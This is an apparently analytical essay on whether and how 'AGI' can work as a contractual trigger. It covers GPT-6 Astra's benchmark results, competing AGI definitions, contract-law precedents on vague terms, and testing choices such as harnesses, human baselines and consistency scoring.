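OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there", but he left others to decide whether Astra met their own definition. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on Astra.

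Neither of them named a test. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) suggests that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI has used that phrase, but the charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. The phrase also doesn't specify which people the system must outperform, or at what tasks.

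Brockman's other remarks point to different thresholds. Fortune reports that Brockman thought computer use, meaning operating ordinary software as a person does, could mark the start of the AGI era. On OpenAI's scale, taking actions for a user is level 3, two levels below the one that The Decoder matched to the charter. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said the real question is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. Brockman also said there that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". A contract would need to identify which of those three models crosses it.

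When Huang first declared in March that AGI had been achieved, he used a different measure, which was whether an AI could build a company worth $1 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’*). He cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot. An AI might build such a company with one successful app and still be unable to do most other kinds of work.

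AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It started from the premise that no generally accepted test exists. Very few of the results amount to a pass or a fail.

Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but its clearest success was on ARC-AGI-3, where it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It surpassed the human baseline on ARC Prize's measure of efficiency, although its overall score depended heavily on the harness (the software around the model during the test). ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and a narrow format. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told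 the Australian Computer Society that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI".

Writing a benchmark into a contract in place of the definition behind it is risky. According to Forrester, ARC-AGI-3 went from unsolvable to solved in six months. If two companies had agreed in the spring of 2026 that AGI meant solving ARC-AGI-3, one could have claimed in September that a model had triggered the clause, even though the benchmark's makers did not call that model AGI.

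Astra scored lower on other benchmarks: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic disciplines, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra still made many errors, but these scores do not show that it fell short of AGI, because nobody has established what score AGI requires on these benchmarks. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed a test with a pass mark, in which completing at least eight of ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to those tasks in his reply to Huang.

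The AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest proposals. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine must converse like a person. In the Lovelace Test, it must create something its designers cannot explain from its design. The evidence from earlier models may well be a fair guide to a newer and stronger one, but if a contract required "the system" to pass, someone would still have to test Astra itself.

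Testers had not directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Some proposals also require a body. In the Coffee Test, for example, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, which a language model cannot do without a robot. This limitation would be decisive under a contract that used the Coffee Test, but it would not count against Astra on DeepMind's scale, because "Levels of AGI" treats physical ability as a bonus.

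The comparison also showed that it can be hard to decide what counts as one system. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. The AGI Society therefore did not credit Astra with everything OpenAI's models could do. A judge applying the 2019 contract with Microsoft, which referred to "a highly autonomous system", would have had to make the same distinction.

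If that contract's definition had still applied, the most relevant evidence would have been about jobs. Tech Trenches, a personal blog, pointed out that the launch materials did not include OpenAI's own test of economic work. DeepMind's scale would not have settled the question either, because it still has no agreed set of tests. Forrester concluded that Astra was a competent AGI, but only by its own, much less demanding definition.

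None of this affected anyone's rights. According to a New Stack report that Siegler quotes, when Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer depended on a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the October 2025 terms, he would have had to answer much more carefully.

### How well could each definition settle a dispute?

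Aguilera Briones's June 2026 framework scores definitions on five criteria. The first is whether competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome. The second is whether it requires breadth across domains, on terms that nobody can adjust after seeing a system's results. The third is whether it states clearly if the system must be autonomous. A definition that says autonomy is unnecessary can still do well here, because an adjudicator knows what to look for. The fourth is how precisely it specifies the standard of comparison, such as the median adult or an expert. The fifth is whether the same rule would give comparable results over time.

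Each definition receives a high, partial or low mark on each criterion.

| Criterion | DeepMind's scale | OpenAI's charter | Psychometric score | Skill-acquisition efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can become an agreed test | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Requires generality | High | Partial | High | High |
| Clear about autonomy | High | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Precise standard of comparison | Partial | Partial | High | High |
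| Stable over time | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

DeepMind's scale gets its high marks because it includes generality as a dimension and grades autonomy separately. It gets only a partial mark for testing, because it has no benchmark, and for its standard of comparison, because the link between human percentiles and levels needs further specification. On stability, Aguilera Briones credits the scale with spreading the question over several levels and being easy to publish in versions, but finds no procedure for revising the levels or choosing benchmarks.

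The psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions have more high marks, but a drafter should not choose by count alone. Aguilera Briones declines to total the marks because a total would hide the differences that matter to a particular user. If the parties expect to argue about supervision, for example, DeepMind's clarity on autonomy may matter more to them than a ready-made test. None of the definitions gets a high mark for stability, which is a serious weakness in a contract that may run for ten years. The skill-acquisition definition lost marks for stability because scores on the first and second versions of its benchmark are not directly comparable.

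The marks need some caution because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring. No second rater has tested the scoring, though the framework includes written decision rules that would make such a test possible. Aguilera Briones also scored the definitions as research tools and deliberately left out contractual triggers, so a clause based on DeepMind's scale could do better or worse than the scale itself, depending on what the drafter adds.

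The framework is most useful for showing where a disagreement comes from. Aguilera Briones applies it to the common argument that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The argument succeeds if one may choose the tasks. It fails under the psychometric definition, which also compares AI with a well-educated adult but requires it to match that adult across the whole range of abilities. Under the charter's definition, it is uncertain whether current AI is AGI without evidence that it can replace workers.

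These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and some of it is out of date. Aguilera Briones cited a best competition score of 24% on the second version of ARC-AGI as a reason to reject the claim. Astra's results on the third version have made that reason much weaker, though ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI. The problem with the choice of tasks remains. A supporter of the claim could object that the psychometric definition sets the bar too high, since a system that does most of what educated adults are paid to do hardly needs a human-like memory. Aguilera Briones accepts that this objection has force but treats it as an argument about which definition should govern. The parties to a contract can have that argument before they sign, when neither knows which answer will favour it.

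### What remains of a scale once a contract picks one level

"Levels of AGI", from DeepMind, and OpenAI's unpublished draft both favour stages because progress is gradual and a yes-or-no test discards most of what testers learn about a system. This is a good reason to use a scale in research, but a contract that makes one level its trigger turns the scale back into a yes-or-no test. If the trigger were the 50th percentile of skilled adults, a system at the 49th and another at the 51st might be impossible to tell apart in use, yet only the second would end the licence.

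Choosing one level also weakens the stability that Aguilera Briones attributes to having multiple levels, because someone who wants to change the result only has to redefine that level's boundary rather than the whole scale.

The scale still has some advantages over the charter's single threshold. A judge deciding whether a system is Competent can compare it with the descriptions of Emerging and Expert systems and with the paper's examples, whereas the charter describes no adjacent levels. DeepMind also treats autonomy separately from performance, so the parties can set a requirement for each or leave autonomy out.

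Parties get more from the scale if their contract uses several levels. The October 2025 agreement tied several consequences to AGI alone. A graded agreement could instead have ended Microsoft's exclusivity at the Competent level, reduced OpenAI's revenue payments at the Expert level and stopped them at the Exceptional level. Less money would have depended on each finding, so a mistake would have done less harm and each side would have had less reason to fight the finding. But the parties might have had three disputes instead of one, and they would have needed a workable test for every level.

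If drafters want only one trigger, they should choose its level based on the purpose of the clause. OpenAI's original condition kept AGI out of a commercial licence, which suggests a high level, because a system that merely matches the median skilled worker could be an ordinary commercial product. A clause that starts safety duties should use a lower level if acting too late would do more harm than acting too early.

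Choosing one of the lower levels, however, risks an early dispute. By September 2026 someone could have picked a favourable list of tasks and made a respectable case that Astra was already Competent, so a contract signed that autumn with Competent AGI as its trigger might have been in dispute from the first day. The parties could reduce this risk by naming existing systems that they agree fall below the chosen level. A judge could later compare a new system with those.

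## Fixing the words of the chosen level

Suppose two companies agree that a licence will end when a system reaches Google DeepMind's Competent level. They might copy the phrase "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults" and add that the system must reach this on most cognitive tasks. Or they might instead use the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Almost every term in both definitions can be read in more than one way, and a judge or arbitrator may have to decide any meaning the companies leave open when they sign.

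### Which tasks count

DeepMind's wording covers cognitive tasks, while the charter's covers economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues note that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value, although some of their value shows up in book sales or a chief executive's success. A system that was bad at consoling a friend would score lower on a test of cognitive tasks, but perhaps not on a test of economically valuable work.

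Physical work has the opposite problem. Building, nursing and cooking are economically valuable, so the charter's words seem to include them, but DeepMind's scale does not require them. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because it shut down its robotics research division in 2021. The shutdown is weaker evidence about the contract with Microsoft, which dates from 2019, when OpenAI still had the division. If physical work counts, a system that outperformed people at every desk job might still not qualify without a capable robotic body.

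### How many tasks are "most"?

In the invented example below, testers have compared a system with skilled adults on ten office tasks. The wages are also invented.

| Task | System's percentile | Hourly wage | Share of all wages paid for the ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating documents | 95 | $28 | 2% |
| Writing software | 92 | $60 | 8% |
| Reviewing contracts | 90 | $55 | 3% |
| Bookkeeping | 85 | $24 | 6% |
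| Analysing data | 80 | $45 | 7% |
| Writing advertisements | 70 | $34 | 4% |
| Answering customers | 55 | $20 | 12% |
| Managing projects | 45 | $48 | 18% |
| Negotiating sales | 30 | $36 | 20% |
| Supervising staff | 5 | $40 | 20% |

If "most" means more than half the tasks, the system is Competent, because it reaches the 50th percentile on seven of the ten. It also qualifies if the parties use its average percentile, which is 64.7. If it must reach the 50th percentile on every task, it does not qualify.

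Each side could quote Morris and colleagues, because their wording for the required share of tasks varies. They mention a 90% rule as an example, without adopting it, and the system would fail it. They also write that showing a system is not AGI at a given level only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Supervising staff would be an obvious candidate.

Other researchers have published stricter rules. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and consider a system to have significant weaknesses if it scores below the human median on even one. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets a threshold for every family of tests and uses the system's worst result within each family. If each task in the table were its own family, the 5 for supervising staff would determine whether the system qualified.

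Requiring the median on every task is a strict standard that few people would meet. If ability at one task were unrelated to ability at the others, only one in 1,024 people who have all ten skills would reach the median on all ten, and about 17% would reach it on at least seven. The true shares would be higher, because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. Still, an employer would not call someone incompetent for being slightly below the median at one task.

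An average has the opposite fault, because excellent translation can make up for hopeless supervision.

The charter's reference to economic value suggests weighting the tasks by wages, which can be done in two ways. If the tasks are weighted by hourly wage, the seven on which the system reaches the median make up 68% of the total, and the system passes. If they are weighted by the total wages employers pay for each task, those seven make up 42%, and it fails. Weighting by total wages also lowers the average percentile from 64.7 to 47.2. The result changes because employers spend far more on project managers, salespeople and supervisors than on translators. A clause worded only as "weighted by wages" would allow either calculation.

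AI also affects wages. If cheap machine translation reduced translators' pay, translation would carry less weight, so a system's success at a task could make the threshold harder to reach. The parties can prevent this by using wage figures from a fixed date.

Even a simple count depends on how finely someone divides the work. Suppose one party split the task of supervising staff into hiring, scheduling, training, appraisal and discipline, and the system failed all five. The system would then reach the median on seven of fourteen tasks, which is half and no longer "most".

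### Which people, and with what tools?

In DeepMind's wording, "skilled" could mean anyone who can do the task, people who do it for a living, or people with a professional licence. If the system's 92 for writing software was measured against everyone who can write a working program, the same work might score 60 against professional programmers. The parties would need to define the comparison group separately for each task.

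OpenAI's charter refers only to "humans". Morris and colleagues describe OpenAI's threshold as labour replacement and match it to their Exceptional level, which requires a system to reach the 99th percentile. A party that wanted a strict reading could cite them, though they do not explain the match, and OpenAI's own wording includes no percentile.

It also matters whether the system is compared with one person or with a different specialist for each task. *A Definition of AGI* uses "a well-educated adult", who would probably be poor at several of the ten tasks. A system could match that adult on every task and still fall below the median bookkeeper, translator and programmer.

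Morris and colleagues also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use AI tools. They suggest that this should depend on the task, and give the example of a self-driving car. Comparing the car with an unaided driver is not very informative if the realistic alternative is a driver with modern safety aids. Burnell and colleagues would give people at least the same tools that the system is expected to use.

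In a contract, this choice could make a difference of years to when a system meets the threshold. If bookkeepers may not use AI, the system has to beat a group whose ability changes slowly. If they may, the group improves with every new model. And if they may use the very system being tested, it can outperform them only if it does better alone than with their help. That might be a sensible test of whether AI could replace bookkeepers, but it is much stricter than asking whether AI is as good as they are.

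### What does "outperform" include?

A tie satisfies DeepMind's "at least" but not "outperform." Neither sentence specifies whether the comparison covers only the quality of the work or also its speed and cost.

Burnell and colleagues treat speed as a separate measurement, because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they consider it important. A system that fixes a software bug in a minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours. Cost can matter just as much. Aguilera Briones cites an expert survey that defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task both better and more cheaply than human workers. If a system reviewed a contract slightly better than a lawyer but used $5,000 of computing power to do it, no client would pay for it. If cost counts, a fall in computing prices could later make the same system AGI without any change in its abilities.

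It may also be unclear whether the system must be doing the work or only be able to do it. Reuters asked whether anyone could measure a system's economically valuable work if it had not been deployed, or if legal or ethical obstacles slowed its use. Morris and colleagues would accept a demonstration. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write instructions that brought out its best work. A contract based on results in ordinary use would therefore trigger later than one based on the best result a specialist could obtain.

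### How much autonomy, and what is the "system"?

The charter's "highly autonomous" could mean that a system works for days without instructions, that it plans its own steps, or that nobody has to approve what it does. Morris and colleagues, who rate autonomy on a separate scale, say even a fully autonomous system should know when to consult people, so on their view an occasional request for help would not disqualify it.

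Owners can run a capable system at a low autonomy level, so the parties should also say whether the autonomy level in use determines if the system meets the threshold. If the level in use is what counts, the owner of a system that could run a company's accounts unaided can keep it below the threshold by adding an approval button for payments.

Tools raise the same problem as the singular "a system" in the 2019 contract. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and may be unable to separate them. They admit that how intelligent a model seems will then depend on its harness, much as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator.

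For a licence, it also matters who built the harness. Microsoft could have put its own software around an OpenAI model and obtained a result that OpenAI's products did not achieve. If the licence ended when "a system" qualified, it would be unclear whether that result counted for the model alone, Microsoft's combined product, or neither. If a thousand copies of a model work as a team, the parties also have to decide whether to compare them with one worker, a thousand workers, or any group of workers that costs the same.

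### When is a term too indefinite to enforce?

At least one litigant, Elon Musk, has asked a court to decide whether an AI model is AGI. In *Musk v. Altman* (2024), an earlier suit in a California state court, his lawyers sought a finding that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, before the court ruled on that question. A judge in such a case might first have to decide whether the term is definite enough to enforce.

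The leading New York case is Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher (1981), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Indefiniteness*. A shop's lease let the tenant renew for five years at "annual rentals to be agreed upon". The landlord demanded $900 a month, while the tenant's appraiser put the market rent at $545.41. New York's highest court refused to set a rent because that would have imposed the court's own idea of the bargain. It said the clause would have been enforceable if it had contained a method for setting the rent or referred to an objective standard outside the lease.

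Eight years later the same court applied that exception generously. Judge Kaye (1989), in *Cobble Hill Nursing Home, Inc. v. Henry and Warren Corp*, enforced an option to buy a nursing home at a price that the state health department would determine under its laws and regulations. The department had set the price at $3,046,352, but the lower courts had held the option unenforceable because the regulations contained no explicit method for pricing a sale. In *Tonkery v. Martina*, the court upheld an option that left the price to appraisers, because the parties had agreed how to choose them and to accept the result.

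Judges are reluctant to rescind a contract because its terms are indefinite. A decision on the New York Courts website describes this as a last resort when the parties clearly intended to be bound. But in another decision, a New York court refused to enforce an agreement to produce a video, partly because it did not say when the producers had to finish.

Under these rules, a clause that ended a licence at "AGI, as the parties shall later agree" would be at serious risk of being held too indefinite to enforce. The charter's wording is safer because it states a standard, however loose, and a court would be especially unwilling to discard it after the parties had invested billions in reliance on the contract. A reference to "Levels of AGI" would help less than the reference to the health department did in Cobble Hill, because no official body applies DeepMind's scale and issues a result. An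 expert panel, such as the one Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in 2025, is closer to the appraisers in Tonkery. If the parties have agreed to accept the panel's finding, a court has much less reason to call the clause indefinite, even if the definition is vague.

The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the United States, lets judges supply a reasonable price when a contract ties the price to a third party's standard and the third party never sets it. Judges can do this because most goods have a market, but they have no comparable source for a reasonable AGI threshold.

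Striking out a vague trigger would also favour one side. If a judge had struck out only the AGI trigger from the 2019 contract, Microsoft would have kept a licence with no AGI limit. OpenAI could have argued that the whole licence had to be struck out, because it would never have granted the licence without that limit.

### How would a court choose between the readings?

If the term is definite enough to enforce, a court next asks whether it is ambiguous. Under the test in *RM Realty Holdings Corp. v Moore*, a New York case about the words "immediately adjacent", a written agreement is ambiguous only if it is reasonably open to more than one interpretation. To decide this, judges look at the entire contract, the parties' relationship and the circumstances in which they signed it.

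Some readings in this dispute would fail that test. "Most" ordinarily means more than half, so a party that wanted it to mean 90% would need support from elsewhere in the contract. The word "humans" in "outperform humans" is much more open, since it could reasonably mean the typical worker or nearly every worker.

The evidence a court will consider when interpreting a contract depends on the jurisdiction. In W.W.W. Associates v. Giancontieri (1990), New York's highest court held that outside evidence cannot create an ambiguity in an agreement that is complete and clear on its face. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in Pacific Gas & Electric v. Thomas Drayage (1968), a judge at least provisionally considers outside evidence, and admits it if it supports a meaning the words can reasonably bear. English judges consider the background that both parties knew, but the House of Lords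 confirmed in Chartbrook v. Persimmon (2009) that they do not use the negotiations to interpret the contract.

Suppose OpenAI had emailed Microsoft during the negotiations to explain that "humans" meant the best worker in each occupation. A California judge would probably read the email, a New York judge would read it only after finding the word ambiguous, and an English judge would normally exclude it as evidence of the word's meaning.

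Later remarks by the parties' executives would be weaker evidence. Reuters reports that Sam Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", while Satya Nadella's benchmark of success was 10% growth in the world economy. Both men were talking about AGI in general rather than interpreting the contract, which the companies had signed six years earlier.

If the evidence does not settle the matter, courts can fall back on a few rules. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) includes contra proferentem, under which a judge reads an unclear term against the party that drafted it. Microsoft could argue that OpenAI supplied the definition, since it comes almost word for word from OpenAI's charter. But judges give this rule little weight when two large companies have negotiated a contract through their lawyers.

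### Could a published scale settle the meaning?

The strongest way to bring a scale into a contract is to name it there. If the contract doesn't name it, a party could try to present the scale as a usage of trade. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, defines a usage of trade as a practice that people in the trade observe so regularly that the parties could expect it to apply.

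A federal court in New York dealt with a similar argument in Frigaliment v. B.N.S. (1960), where the buyer had ordered "chicken" and received old stewing birds. The buyer claimed that people in the trade used the word only for young birds. It lost because the witnesses disagreed and other evidence, including government regulations that the contract indirectly referenced, supported the seller's broader meaning.

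Nobody could currently show a settled usage for AGI, because the leading definitions measure different things. The House of Lords faced this problem in Scammell v. Ouston (1941). It held that an agreement to sell a van "on hire-purchase terms" failed because such terms came in many forms and nothing showed which the parties meant. In Hillas v. Arcos (1932), however, it enforced a loosely worded option to buy timber because the parties' earlier dealings and the practice of the timber trade filled the gaps.

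A scale could still serve as background evidence, much as the regulations did in the chicken case, but its relevance depends on when it was published. DeepMind's paper appeared in November 2023, so it is weak evidence of what Microsoft and OpenAI meant in July 2019. It would be more relevant to their agreement of October 2025, by which time both companies would have known about it. Even then, it would be better evidence that a reading was reasonable than that the parties had chosen it. A judge would find support in the paper for several levels, and might become more convinced that the contract was ambiguous.

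### What makes "material adverse effect" workable?

A commercial lawyer might object that contracts often rely on vague terms. Many merger agreements let the buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse effect". Parties continue to use this phrase although it sets no numerical threshold and billions of dollars can depend on it.

Judges have made the phrase more exact. In IBP (2001), Delaware's Court of Chancery, applying New York law, asked whether an event substantially threatened the company's earning power over a significant period. In Hexion v. Huntsman (2008), it put the burden of proof on the buyer and looked for a decline that would last years rather than months. The court first allowed a buyer to withdraw from a merger on this ground in Akorn v. Fresenius (2018), where the judge estimated that the target's regulatory problems would cost about $900 million, or 21%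 of the value implied by the merger price.

In all these decisions, the judges could compare a company's earnings with those of earlier years, using accounts that both sides understood. Merger agreements also usually list events that do not count, such as a general recession. For AGI clauses, there are no earlier decisions and no equivalent of the accounts, and the parties may not even agree on which people to compare the system with.

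Other vague terms also need some measure. In *Mocca Lounge* (1983), a New York appeals court held that a promise to use "best efforts" is enforceable only if there are clear guidelines for judging those efforts. Aguilera Briones raises a deeper worry that people who disagree about AGI often disagree about what is valuable in intelligence, so more evidence about a system may not lead them to agree. People disagree about what is "reasonable" for similar reasons, but courts can apply that word every day because they have the authority to decide and many earlier cases to compare, which an AGI trigger would lack.

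Some industries have stopped relying on vague triggers. Reuters cites catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after disasters such as hurricanes. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their agreement covered. Since then, such bonds have increasingly used triggers that are easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotechnology companies often tie later payments to a drug's approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, to avoid arguing about whether the drug works.

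The parties to an AGI clause could at least borrow the burden of proof from merger law and require whoever says that AGI has arrived to prove it. In the ten-task example, this would help if testers were unsure whether the system's true percentile for answering customers was 55 or 48. It would not help the parties agree on whether seven tasks out of ten count as "most", because a burden of proof resolves doubts about facts, not about the meaning of a word.

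## Testing whether a system has reached the level

Even if the two companies agree on what every word in the definition of "Competent" means, someone still has to choose the tasks, measure how well people do them, run the system under fixed conditions, score its work, combine the scores and compare the result with a pass mark. Recent results show that the same model can pass or fail depending on the choices testers make at these steps.

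### DeepMind's protocol

The fullest published procedure, by Burnell and colleagues, is built around their ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic eight.

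Testing has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

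Two of the profiles Burnell and colleagues describe could serve as a contractual threshold. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each one and would probably do well in many real settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues do not say that either profile amounts to AGI, so the parties to a contract would have to choose which to use.

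They would also have to build much of the test. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good benchmarks are public. They suggest more than one way to combine task scores into a score for a faculty, but do not choose one. The profiles in their paper are hypothetical, and they say researchers still need to find out how much a weakness in each faculty matters in real work.

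The protocol also does not measure DeepMind's own Competent level as written, because its human sample is not limited to adults skilled at each task. A system that kept accounts better than 60% of the sample might still be worse at it than almost every bookkeeper.

### Choosing the tasks

Any test covers only a sample of the work in the definition, and a different sample can change the verdict. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 97.6% on one set of very hard mathematics problems and 3% on another.

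The first set was Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its problems, each based on a short research project. The second was a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five AI models on them, with a budget of $300 per problem. Nobody had solved these problems when the set was assembled, so a contract that compares AI with people would have little reason to include them. But a clause that referred only to "advanced mathematics" would allow either set.

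AI can quickly pass a threshold even when the parties choose the hardest available test. When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. By then, different models had together solved every problem in the tier at least once, but a contract that refers to "a system" would need one model's score.

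The way testers filter questions also affects the result. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of simple questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel had got it wrong in four attempts. They also dropped any group of questions if fewer than three in four people could answer its original version. This filtering is a good way to find weaknesses in AI, but it makes people look better relative to AI than a random sample of simple questions would. Parties who want a fair comparison could agree on a list of tasks and draw from it at random.

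Some test questions will also be faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version of FrontierMath, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of its problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. Expert mathematicians had vetted these problems, so parties should expect errors in their own test and decide in advance who may correct them.

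### Measuring people

Ranking a system by percentile requires data on how people perform, which most benchmarks lack. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, found that 146 papers included a human baseline and 305 did not. Where baselines exist, they often come from small groups that were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that claims of "human-level" AI therefore depend on both the benchmark and the people sampled. They propose estimating how the whole world's population would do on each question, using a language model to extrapolate from the groups that researchers have tested. That may help research, but in a contract, whether one AI model passed would depend partly on another model's estimates of human performance.

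The ARC-AGI-3 games have one of the better baselines. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. But its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed that level, which excludes those who gave up. A system that matches the baseline may therefore be doing better than the median person who tried.

A score on this benchmark is also easy to misread as a percentile. It compares the system's actions with the human baseline, and the average person does not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If that estimate roughly holds for ARC Prize's private games too, a system that scored 60% would outperform the average tester. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but it based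 its estimate on ARC Prize's own game logs.

The number of people in the comparison group matters as much as who they are. Suppose a system answers customers better than 55 of 100 skilled workers. If those workers are a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of all such workers it outperforms runs from about 45% to 64%, so the test cannot show whether the system is above the median. At the same observed rate, testers would need about 385 workers to show that it is above the median. Ten tasks, each with a different profession, would require about 3,850 people. A 99th-percentile threshold is even harder to test, because in a sample of 100 the result depends on the one or two best performers.

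*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to disclose how they recruited the human participants, how uncertain the human result is, and how the human test differed from the AI test. Parties to an AGI clause would need to settle the same points before the test.

### Fixing the harness and the effort

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and varied how much reasoning the model did. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

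| Reasoning effort | Score with Standard harness | Score with Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If the pass mark were 90%, Astra would pass at every effort setting in the second harness and fail at every setting in the first. Extra computing power does not explain the difference, since the run that scored 99.9% cost less ($18,817) than the one that scored 62.7% ($26,098).

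Both harnesses are defensible. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI prefers tests that use the settings in its own products. When it preserved an earlier model's reasoning and condensed its history, that model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's approach seems more suitable for a licence that depends on what a product can do, because customers would use the product with those settings. A common harness would be fairer if a clause depends on which of several companies reaches a level first.

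Published comparisons can mix scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different harnesses. ARC Prize's *Results* lists similar figures for the two models, 99.95% and 7.78%. A clause that referred only to "the score published by ARC Prize" could therefore lead to a dispute about which score it meant.

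Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. It can include reasoning, better prompts, more tools or more attempts. Epoch AI lets a model run Python code on each FrontierMath problem and use up to a million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). A contract needs similar limits. If it only requires that a system "can" do a task, the side that wants a pass can always ask for another attempt with more tokens.

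### Scoring one attempt or many

Testers can give credit for one success, for the average success rate or only for consistent success. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, in each of two runs. The six were not the same each time, so the model solved eight different problems, or 17%, across the two runs.

*Humanity's First Exam* measures how consistently a model answers correctly. Its 544 questions form 136 groups, each consisting of a question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on 18 models. From those runs they calculated how often a model answers a question correctly on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 86% of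 the groups.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Groups with all 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If the pass mark were 90%, twelve of the 18 models would pass on a single try, but only GPT-6.2 Astra would pass on consistency. That pass is uncertain because its score has a margin of 4.3 points either way.

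A test of consistency is fair only if people take it too. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they did not answer the variants or repeat the test. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being correct, a person would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is likely to be higher, because a person who understands a question will probably answer its variants correctly too. Still, a contract that demanded near-perfect consistency from AI without measuring it in people might set a standard that few people could meet.

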